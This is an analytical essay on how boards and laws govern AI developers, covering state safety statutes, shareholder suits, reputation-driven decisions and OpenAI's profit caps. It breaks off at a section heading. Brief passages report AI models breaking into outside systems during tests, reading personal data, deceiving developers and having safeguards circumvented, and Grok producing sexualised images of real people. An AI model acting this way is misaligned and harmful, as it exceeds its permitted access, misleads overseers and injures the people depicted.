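| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

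SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using models internally.

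The most important provision for directors makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. Suppose a company commits in its framework to two weeks of outside testing before a release, and managers ask the board to approve a launch after four days. Before 2026, the directors could treat the broken promise as a matter of ethics and reputation. Now they would be approving a violation of California law, and their minutes would resemble Regions Bank's more than Boeing's. The $1 million penalty is trivial for such a company, but if the launch led to a disaster, shareholders could try to recover the whole loss from the directors.

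One weakness of the rule is that the company writes the framework, so a board could reduce its legal exposure by approving a weaker framework with vague promises that are hard to break. The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Agents that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not qualify unless they had also deceived their developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

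SB 53 does not require a safety committee, but its quarterly whistleblower reports to directors make it harder for a board to claim it was not told about a problem. A report that identifies a specific breach of the framework would be much closer to a true red flag than the general updates in the Boeing case.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law. New York's law gives regulators more room to write detailed rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The state opened a registration portal in November 2026, and developers including OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that starts in 2027.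 It is the first to require outside audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. Those audits could give directors information that managers do not control.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft congressional bill from June that would override state AI laws for three years, though directors would be unwise to plan on it becoming law.

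The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers boards in the most detail. The code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it meets its binding duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories must make someone responsible for overseeing the most serious risks from their models. The code suggests a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body, such as a council. It also calls for an executive who owns the risks, staff who monitor them and someone who can assure the overseeing body that the safeguards are adequate. The SSC seems to qualify as an overseeing body.

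Under the code, people with these responsibilities must also have appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. This could be a problem for OpenAI, whose SSC has no known staff of its own. A company with $50 billion in annual turnover could be fined $1.5 billion.

### The Meta privacy suit

The case against Meta's directors shows what can happen when a company is already under a clear legal duty. In 2012 Facebook settled a privacy investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and accepted an order governing how it handled users' data. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of users. The FTC concluded that Facebook had violated the order, and the company paid $5 billion in 2019.

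Shareholders alleged that directors and executives had failed to make the company obey the order. They also alleged that the board had overpaid the FTC to protect Mark Zuckerberg from personal liability. The defendants denied the allegations. Shareholders filed the first complaint in April 2018, and the court ruled in May 2023 that the main claims could proceed. The shareholders' lawyers then questioned 26 witnesses, and four attempts at mediation failed.

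The trial began on 16 July 2025. The two sides agreed to settle the next morning, before Zuckerberg had testified. They kept the amount secret until November, when a court filing showed it was $190 million (Insurance Journal, 2025). The court approved the settlement in April 2026.

The $190 million settlement is large for an oversight claim, but it is less than 3% of the $7 billion or more that the shareholders had sought. Insurers are paying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026), so the settlement is a weak deterrent to the individuals involved. It also spared the judge from deciding whether any of them had acted in bad faith.

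It took more than seven years of litigation for Meta to agree to some useful governance reforms. Zuckerberg will no longer rule on directors' potential conflicts of interest, a power a chief executive should never have had over the people overseeing him. A board committee will receive quarterly summaries of all identified privacy issues, and employees will have clearer ways to report suspected violations.

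### The first oversight suits over AI

In 2026 shareholders began to bring similar suits over AI training data. On 24 April a shareholder sued 14 current and former directors and officers of the software company Adobe, alleging that they knowingly let the company train small language models on pirated books. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on the liability of directors and officers, called the suit an example of a copyright dispute turning into a claim against a board. It expected the usual defences, including the argument that the shareholder should have asked the board to act before suing. Apple's directors and executives face a comparable suit, described in Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*.

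Alphabet's directors face two lawsuits. In September the Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System sued over a long series of privacy violations at Google. On 11 November the shareholder Phil Rosen sued 13 directors and officers, including Sundar Pichai, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Bot Mutiny's *Rosen v. Pichai* (2026) reports his allegations that Google trained its models on pirated datasets and extracted people's voiceprints without the written consent that Illinois law requires. Rosen accuses the defendants of an "ask forgiveness not approval" approach. The Adobe complaint contains the same phrase, which suggests that lawyers are working from a template.

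These plaintiffs have made a sensible claim, because they accuse directors of knowingly breaking the law and not merely of taking risks, but they still have to prove that the directors knew. The legality of training on copyrighted work is disputed, and directors who relied on their lawyers' advice that it was lawful would have a good defense. Using pirated copies is harder to defend. In 2025 a federal judge held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated ones was not, and the company settled with authors for $1.5 billion.

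None of these four suits accuses a board of neglecting a model's safety. The shareholders could cite established copyright and privacy statutes, while SB 53 had been in force for less than a year and the RAISE Act had not yet taken effect.

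## How boards weigh reputation against ethical conduct

Bad publicity reaches directors the same day, while a shareholder lawsuit takes years. Large companies mention reputation more often than any other risk from AI, according to counts by several organisations. There is far less evidence about what directors do when protecting the company's reputation conflicts with protecting other people.

### What companies disclose about AI

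Listed American companies must describe their main risks to investors in an annual report, Form 10-K. *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025), by the Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in reports available by 15 August 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the share was 12% in 2023 and 58% in 2024. Reputation was the most commonly mentioned AI risk, cited by 38% of companies, while 20% cited cybersecurity.

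Many of these reputational worries have little to do with ethics. The largest group, 45 companies, feared embarrassment from AI projects that didn't work as promised, which can happen without hurting anyone outside the company. Another 42 feared mistakes in products that customers use, and 24 feared mishandling private data.

Far more companies warn of AI risks than have formal board oversight of AI, though the size of the gap depends on which companies one counts. Two sources draw on data from firms that advise investors on how to vote. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) covers 3,048 American companies, and Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026) uses Glass Lewis's data on the S&P 100. *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (2026), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, gives the accounting firm EY's latest counts of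 directors' skills. PwC, another accounting firm, surveys directors. It previewed its 2026 results in *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), and SC Media reported a finding from the 2025 survey. *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* updates the Conference Board's count.

| Sample | Year | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 2025 | 83% disclose AI as a risk | The Conference Board |
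| S&P 500 | 2025 | 38% name reputation among their AI risks | The Conference Board |
| 3,048 US companies | Published 2026 | 8% disclose that the board oversees AI | ISS |
| S&P 100 | 2025 | 54% disclose that the board oversees AI; about 34% name a committee | Wenger |
| S&P 500 | 2026 | 17% have a technology committee | PwC |
| S&P 500 | 2026 | 37% cite AI experience for at least one director | Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance |
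| Directors surveyed by PwC | 2025 | 35% of boards have formally made AI part of their oversight | SC Media |
| Directors surveyed by PwC | 2026 | 71% call AI the board skill most in need of strengthening | PwC |

The number of S&P 500 companies that name a committee for AI more than tripled in a single year, according to EY figures reported in *Proxy Season Trends & Takeaways* (Morrison, 2025). Most of them chose the audit committee, which is convenient because it already reviews other risks. But its members are much more used to asking how a risk could harm the company than how it could harm anyone else.

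Nearly all these figures are for companies that use AI rather than develop it. Of the six developers, only Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were in the S&P 500 in 2025. A bank's directors may worry that a chatbot will misquote a mortgage rate, while a developer's directors have to consider what millions of people, and increasingly the models themselves, might do with a new capability.

Neither disclosures nor surveys show what directors say to one another. A company can name a committee for AI that spends little time on it, or discuss AI at every board meeting without disclosing that it does. The National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting of risk disclosures "inherently defensive", but adds that what companies choose to highlight is still revealing. Surveys may be biased too, because directors are describing their own diligence and PwC sells advice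 to the companies they oversee.

### Why reputation gets onto the agenda

A scandal happens at a particular time and attracts press coverage, and journalists usually want a quick comment. Directors hear about it from friends and investors, and may have to answer for it at their other companies. In a 2024 Glass Lewis survey, 65% of American investors wanted every company to disclose how its board oversees AI governance and ethics.

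Disclosure rules are another reason boards pay more attention to reputation than to ethical conduct. A company has to tell investors what could hurt their investment, so its lawyers write a passage about reputation each year, and someone on the board normally reads it. Most companies don't draft a list of the people their products could hurt, because they have no similar duty to do so.

Directors who rely on reputation as a warning tend to miss harm that is slow, scattered or hard to trace, especially when it falls on people who are not customers and so cannot punish the company by cancelling a subscription. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, gives several examples from a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. A fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged a person in the Netherlands, a Polish doctor's skills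 eroded through reliance on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker had the traumatic job of labelling toxic content.

### A flaw that is cheaper to leave alone

Reputation and ethics can diverge widely. Suppose a company sells an AI system that wrongly rejects some people's insurance claims. The flaw will cost those people $100 million, and the company can fix it for $30 million. The company will lose $200 million in business if the public finds out about the flaw, and nothing otherwise.

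In a hypothetical case, a flaw would cause outsiders $100 million of harm. Fixing it would cost the company $30 million, and exposure would cost it $200 million. A board that gives outsiders' losses the same weight as the company's own should fix the flaw whatever the chance of exposure, because the fix costs less than the harm it prevents. A board that thinks only about reputation compares the cost of the fix with the expected loss from exposure. At a 10% chance of exposure, that loss is $20 million, so the board leaves the flaw alone. It would fix the flaw only if the chance were above 15%, where the expected loss exceeds $30 million.

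| Situation | Company's expected cost if it leaves the flaw | Cost of the fix | Cheaper for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of exposure | $20 million | $30 million | Leave it |
| 15% chance | $30 million | $30 million | No difference |
| 20% chance | $40 million | $30 million | Fix it |
| 20% chance, cut to 5% by spending $5 million on secrecy | $15 million | $30 million | Leave it and hide it |
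| 10% chance, plus $100 million in compensation if exposed | $30 million | $30 million | No difference |

Disclosure and whistleblowing work mainly by raising the chance of exposure. If the company had to publish its error rates, or an employee could safely take the evidence to a regulator, that chance might rise from 10% to 20%, and even a board that cared nothing for the claimants would pay for the fix. An internal whistleblowing channel has a weaker effect because the public may never hear of the complaint, but it creates a record that a court or a journalist might later obtain.

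A board that reasons this way also has a motive to hide the flaw. In the fourth row of the table, secrecy costs half as much as the repair, and the claimants still lose $100 million. Rules that punish concealment separately, or protect the people who reveal it, make secrecy less attractive. Making the company compensate the claimants adds their losses to the cost of exposure, which lowers the break-even chance from 15% to 10%.

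In practice nobody can tell a 10% chance of exposure from a 16% chance. The estimate will probably come from managers who built the product and would be blamed for the flaw, so it is likely to be low. Fear of publicity can also make a board spend too much on a flaw. If the same flaw cost outsiders only $5 million and had a 20% chance of exposure, a board guarding its reputation would still spend $30 million on it, money that might have prevented much more harm elsewhere.

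### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

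Grok's images were certain to be noticed because they appeared on X, one of the world's most-watched websites, but the consequences for xAI seemed small. On 6 January 2026, while the scandal was in the news, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors. Three days later, X limited Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of images but also meant charging for the ability to make them.

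Governments had more effect. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. California's Attorney General announced another on 14 January, and X said the same day that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines and lost markets mattered more than embarrassment, although the company may already have been working on the change.

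There is no public account of what xAI's directors did about the images. The company was private and controlled by Elon Musk, so it had no duty to publish one. SpaceX, which took over xAI a few weeks later, told investors in its listing documents that laws on content and the protection of young people could lead to penalties and a loss of users. That disclosure does not show whether any director had asked how to prevent a recurrence.

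### Meta's chatbot rules on minors

Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the rules were genuine, but said that the examples allowing such conversations were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Two weeks later, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

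The case closely follows the worked example. Children faced much the same danger before and after the reporter's call, but the chance of exposure had gone from modest to certain, which prompted Meta to change the text. The company's own checks had not stopped the rules. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them.

Wenger notes that Meta's 2025 proxy statement gave the board's Privacy and Product Compliance Committee oversight of "youth and well-being" and of AI development. Meta would therefore count as a success in most of the surveys above. Yet the company has not shown that the committee ever saw the chatbot rules or asked what the chatbots could say to a thirteen-year-old. The rules ran to more than 200 pages, and a committee could reasonably leave most of them to managers, but its members had most reason to ask for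 the part about conversations with children.

In a court filing made public in January 2026, New Mexico, which was suing Meta over child safety, alleged that Mark Zuckerberg had resisted restrictions that staff proposed for chatbots talking to minors. Meta replied that the state was citing documents selectively. Zuckerberg both chairs the board and runs the company, so if the allegation is true, the other directors were relying on one of the people whose decision they needed to question.

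### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's case is different because the company accepted an obvious loss. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the court record in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Dario Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*).

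President Trump then directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and his department ordered it removed within 180 days. By June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported.

In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic and called the government's actions retaliatory, but on 25 September an appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation two to one. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

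Anthropic could not decide how to respond to the Pentagon on reputation alone, because either choice would make some people think worse of it. Albergotti (2026) found in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that the company's biggest backers stayed publicly silent. Among six investors who spoke to Fortune (2026), one said he disagreed with the company and another was disappointed that it was airing a national security dispute in public, though many others supported it. Amodei's employees largely backed him, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) suggested that the company's stance might help it recruit idealistic engineers. Giving in would have pleased the government but damaged the company's reputation among its employees, whom it finds hardest to replace.

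The ethics are also disputed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who handled much of the dispute, argued that an elected government, rather than individual companies, should decide how the military uses technology. This is a serious objection to a private firm setting limits on national defence, but a weaker one to a supplier declining a contract. Companies decline contracts all the time, and in this case the government was able to buy from another supplier.

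The case is good evidence that an AI company will sometimes give up business over a stated limit, but it doesn't show what part Anthropic's directors played. Amodei is one of them, but he spoke as chief executive, and the company has published no account of a board discussion or vote. A dispute of this size probably reached the board, but the directors may have debated the refusal for days and backed it on principle, or Amodei may simply have told them about it.

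### Where concern for reputation helps

Concern for reputation can lead a company to protect people sooner than the law would. Meta removed the passages about children within days of a reporter's questions, before any court could have ordered it to. Directors who doubt that they may spend shareholders' money to protect outsiders can justify a safety measure if it also protects the brand. Corporate customers, who provide much of the revenue at a company like Anthropic, can also leave after one serious incident. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who treats misbehaving models as an ordinary operational risk that could slow deployments and damage customers' trust.

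A company that wants to be admired also makes public promises. Employees can cite them when they disagree with a manager, journalists can check them, and a legislature can make them binding, as California did with developers' safety frameworks. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, expects Anthropic's stock market listing to add to this pressure. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), he said that many more people would now be asking the company questions, and that it would answer partly to build investors' trust.

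Boards have good reason to use reputation as one source of pressure for ethical conduct. It works best when outsiders can see the conduct and customers care about it. But much of what matters in AI safety happens in private, such as a skipped test or an alert that nobody followed up.

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for publicising ethical principles, committees or warnings that change little, in order to win trust or discourage regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger helped popularise it in 2019. He had served on the European Commission's expert group on AI and complained that industry members had got the "red lines" taken out of its guidelines. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti replied the next year that people who dismiss all corporate ethics work as washing also lose its useful parts.

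Google's motto "Don't Be Evil" shows how little a promise may bind a company. Google put the motto in its prospectus when it listed its shares in 2004, but the words had no legal force, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning them. Meta's chatbot rules are a less clear case of ethics washing. The company had a chief ethicist and a responsible board committee, and it still allowed the passages about children. That could be ethics washing, but it could equally be a sincere process that worked badly, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

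The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that for years Anthropic gave up little by talking about existential risk, because this marked it out as the safety-conscious developer while it went on building the technology. That is a fair point, but the company lost a large customer in its dispute with the Pentagon, which suggests that its position is more than marketing. Anthropic has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, though this is little evidence of whether its models are safe.

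Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". Cost is a useful but incomplete test, because an expensive and very public stand can still be good for the brand. A board that wants to know whether its company's principles are real should look for a decision that cost money and that outsiders were unlikely to hear about. It could ask the head of safety for the last three launches that staff delayed or changed for safety reasons without announcing it. If there are none, the principles may be mostly for display.

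### How Anthropic's prospectus describes harm

When Anthropic applied to list its shares in October 2026, it had to disclose its risks in writing and could be held legally liable if it misled investors. The risk section of its prospectus runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In it, the company warns of rogue models, biological weapons and the loss of human oversight. Investors still bought a record $81.3 billion of shares in November (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

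Anthropic says its fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, because customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts. It also lists Amodei's personal reputation as a risk factor, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic also says that any serious accident at a competitor could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", as quoted by Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

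The filing describes harm to the public in more dramatic but vaguer terms. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the central passage, in which Anthropic says that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company does not add its own estimate of the danger. Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and downplays it considerably. Amodei himself has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

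Anthropic is blunter elsewhere in the prospectus. It says that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have already got round them. It also discloses that four of its models broke into real outside systems during security tests, and that one model read an individual's personal information. It warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. The prospectus is written for investors, for whom this means a loss the company would have to bear itself, but the company could also run out of money before it has compensated the victims.

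Chakravorti's main complaint is that Anthropic's prospectus presents harms only as possible costs to the company. He found one passing mention of people relying too heavily on AI and none of workers losing their skills. The criticism is accurate but a little unfair, because any company's prospectus would read much the same way. It becomes a problem if directors treat their own prospectus as a complete list of what the company might do wrong.

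Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that its safety positions could bring "political backlash", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, and that its statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A board concerned only with the company's reputation could conclude that the company should say less about those risks.

Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the people harmed by its products. The idea is good, though he has a stake in it because his own register would be an obvious source. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), whose foreword promises "an honest accounting" and then describes faster Ebola reports in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and more than 33,000 serious software flaws that security workers found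 with Claude. Those are real benefits, and his proposed statement would set the harms beside them, with who suffered each one and what the company did for them. Anthropic's lawyers would probably object that plaintiffs could quote it in court, and the directors would then have to decide whether the people affected should have the information anyway.

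## Profit caps: how OpenAI limited investors' returns from 2019 to 2025

OpenAI tried to weaken the pressure for profit by limiting in advance how much its investors could earn. From 2019 to 2025, it capped what each investor could receive at a multiple of the amount they had invested. The nonprofit that controlled the company had a right to everything above the caps.

### Why OpenAI created a capped-profit company

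OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By early 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and researchers, but a nonprofit can't raise money by selling shares. An ordinary company can, but its shareholders own all the profits. That didn't suit OpenAI, whose founders thought they might build something worth more than any existing business and wanted everyone to benefit from it.

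In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a compromise, a "capped-profit" company called OpenAI LP. It was a limited partnership. The nonprofit was the general partner, which runs the business, and its board controlled the company. Investors and employees were limited partners, who have a financial stake but little say. All of them agreed in writing that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. OpenAI put this warning in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork.

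Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. This rule mattered from the start because the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a director, was one of the first investors. OpenAI also said that, to avoid a dangerous race, it would merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if its investors then received nothing.

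Investors in start-ups usually get much more influence than OpenAI's did. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms insist on board seats and often hold enough votes to control the board. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and got no board seat, but it did get a veto over some decisions. According to the technology news site GeekWire, an internal OpenAI memo listed "Major Decisions" that needed approval from limited partners who had contributed most of the money. These included mergers, payouts and changes to the company's structure. Microsoft had contributed 85%. Unless the agreement made an exception for the Charter, OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's consent to keep its promise to merge at its investors' expense.

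### The caps OpenAI agreed

First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their money. The Next Web reported on a trial exhibit from Musk's lawsuit that lists five of these investors. Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's foundation invested $50 million each, the University of Michigan $20 million, a Y Combinator fund $10 million and the trust of Paul Buchheit, who created Gmail, $3 million. The cap limited the return on their combined $133 million to $13.3 billion. The exhibit gives Michigan's stake a target redemption value of $2 billion. This is almost certainly the most Michigan could receive under the cap, because it is exactly 100 times the investment, although The Next Web took it to be the stake's present worth.

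TechCrunch noted in 2019 why some people thought the structure was "limited" in name only, and they had a point. Khosla invested at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Without dilution from later fundraising, OpenAI would have had to be worth more than $100 billion before the cap reduced Khosla's return.

OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected them to be lower than the first round's cap of 100 times the investment. Microsoft was not part of that round, Fortune (2019) reported, so the 100-times cap never applied to most of the money OpenAI raised. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Musk testified in 2026 that capped investments were consistent with a charitable mission unless the limits were set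 too high, according to The Mendocino Voice. Hood's assessment suggests that OpenAI's cap was close to being too high from the start.

By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post that collected the public evidence. Microsoft's later terms fit that description. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported from the trial that Microsoft had invested about $13 billion through early 2023 and was aiming for a return of $92 billion, about seven times its investment.

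Microsoft's $92 billion cap was also going to rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it, according to California Insider. Ignoring inflation and any payments along the way, four 20% increases would have brought it to about $191 billion. The Information and *The Economist* had reported the 20% rule in 2023, but the forum post reported finding no acknowledgement of it from OpenAI. The omission was serious because few investments earn 20% a year for long, so a cap that grows that fast can stay out of reach of a very successful company for many years.

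### How the payoff worked

An investor received the lesser of two amounts:

payout = min(*s* × *D*, *m* × *I*)

Here *D* is the total money the company distributes, *s* is the investor's share of it, *I* is the sum invested and *m* is the cap multiple. Suppose someone invested $10 million for a 1% share, with returns capped at 100 times their investment, or $1 billion. If the company distributes $50 billion, they receive their full 1%, or $500 million. If it distributes $300 billion, 1% would be $3 billion, so they receive $1 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $2 billion.

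The next table uses a hypothetical example that is much simpler than OpenAI's real terms. Investors put in $10 billion, and their returns are capped at 20 times that amount. The company pays them first, up to $200 billion, and the nonprofit gets whatever remains. The last column shows what the nonprofit would get from an ordinary 26% stake, the same size as the stake it received in the 2025 restructuring.

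| Total value | Investors, with the cap | Nonprofit, with the cap | Nonprofit, with a flat 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $250 billion | $200 billion | $50 billion | $65 billion |
| $1 trillion | $200 billion | $800 billion | $260 billion |

The cap and the flat stake are worth the same to the nonprofit when *V* − 200 = 0.26*V*, where *V* is the total value in billions of dollars. This gives a break-even value of about $270 billion. The flat stake is worth more to the nonprofit until the total reaches that value, after which the cap's advantage grows by 74 cents with every extra dollar.

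The break-even point depends heavily on the ceiling. If the $200 billion ceiling grew by 20% a year for four years, it would reach about $415 billion, and the break-even point would rise to about $560 billion. If investors' combined ceiling were $1 trillion, the total would have to exceed about $1.35 trillion before the cap served the nonprofit better.

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion by June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. That valuation is today's price for profits that may never arrive, whereas the table counts money the company has actually paid out, so comparing it with the $270 billion does not show that the nonprofit made a terrible bargain. OpenAI had also raised more than $10 billion under its caps, which pushes the real break-even point higher.

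### What a cap does to a board's incentives

A cap gives investors no reason to want less profit until their returns reach it. An investor who has received twice their money under a cap of seven times wants the next dollar as much as any shareholder does, and so does an employee whose stake is below its cap. At the time of the staff revolt in November 2023, OpenAI's valuation was too low for Khosla's stake to have reached its cap, even if it had never been diluted. The "superstakeholders" described in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* therefore had almost the same financial interests as they would have at an uncapped company.

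OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft in these years look thoroughly commercial. GeekWire reported that in February 2021 Altman told Microsoft's team he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". According to Murati's notes from the time, the most-cited goal inside OpenAI in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that OpenAI needed to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment, of up to $10 billion. A company that needs new money every year or two has to please investors now, even if it plans to give profits away later.

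The cap also covered only returns on investment, not Microsoft's income from selling computing power to OpenAI. Hood pointed out in 2019 that Microsoft would make most of its money from those sales if OpenAI succeeded. In 2025, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also collects a share of OpenAI's revenue, and according to GeekWire, The Information reported a separate limit of $38 billion on those payments.

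Incentives change near the cap, though not always for the better. Suppose the board in the illustrative example can choose between a cautious plan that will certainly produce $200 billion and a gamble with even odds of $400 billion or nothing. The cautious plan gives investors all $200 billion and the nonprofit nothing, while the gamble gives each an average of $100 billion. Investors therefore prefer the cautious plan, but the nonprofit does better on average with the gamble. With a flat 26% stake, the nonprofit would expect $52 billion from either plan.

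A capped structure can therefore give the nonprofit a stronger financial reason to gamble than its investors have. The directors' duty was to the mission, not the nonprofit's finances, so they should have refused any gamble that endangered the public. But directors who sincerely wanted to give away hundreds of billions of dollars could have convinced themselves that such a gamble was justified.

A profit cap determines who receives a company's profits but doesn't govern how its directors run it. A board could release a badly tested model, break a promise to its users or close its safety team without breaching any investor's cap. OpenAI had other rules to govern conduct, chiefly the requirement to put the Charter ahead of profit and the nonprofit's control of the company. Those rules would have worked the same way whatever the size of the cap, or without one.

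The cap also gave no one a right to enforce the mission. The agreements made it hard for investors to complain when the board put the Charter first. Members of the public could not sue if the board failed to do so, or if it gave away the value above the caps, even though the public was supposed to receive most of that value. The Attorneys General could act because they supervise charities, with or without a cap. Musk sued as a former donor and lost.

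### Why investors wanted the caps gone

By 2025, OpenAI's valuation had risen enough for the caps to begin to matter. Not For Private Gain notes that investors valued the company at $157 billion in October 2024, already above the level at which an undiluted first-round stake would reach 100 times its cost. A year later the valuation was $500 billion. Investors deciding whether to buy at such prices consider how much more the company could gain in value, and a low cap would take away much of that gain.

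Microsoft's returns were originally capped at a target of $92 billion, before annual increases. After the restructuring, it held about 27% of the company, worth approximately $135 billion according to OpenAI. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first is a limit on future payments and the second is a market estimate. But removing the cap meant that Microsoft's stake could keep growing as long as the company did, whereas its earlier claim would have stopped growing once OpenAI paid it off.

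New investors also had leverage, because a financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of 2025, GeekWire found in court documents. OpenAI also told California's Attorney General that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent rounds because of its structure. The economist Luigi Zingales had argued that a cap of 100 times the investment hardly limited OpenAI's ability to raise money. His argument was reasonable for the first round but weak for investors whose returns were capped at seven times or less.

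Altman defended the change in a May 2025 letter to employees, writing that capped profits had made sense when one organisation seemed likely to dominate the development of AGI, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. He said OpenAI was moving to a normal structure in which everyone had stock. This explanation is only partly convincing, because if competition keeps OpenAI's profits modest, the caps never take effect and investors lose nothing by keeping them. Investors' eagerness to remove the caps suggests that they saw a fair chance of enormous profits.

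Simplicity is a stronger argument for removing the caps. Investors with different caps can disagree about the same plan because one has already reached its cap and another has not. Stock is also much easier to price and to sell to the public. OpenAI says that under the new structure all stockholders, including the nonprofit, share proportionally in any increase in value. That gives the nonprofit something at every level of success. Before the change, it reportedly had about 2% of the equity plus the right to profits above the caps, so it would have received very little if OpenAI had prospered without exceeding them.

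### Whether the public lost

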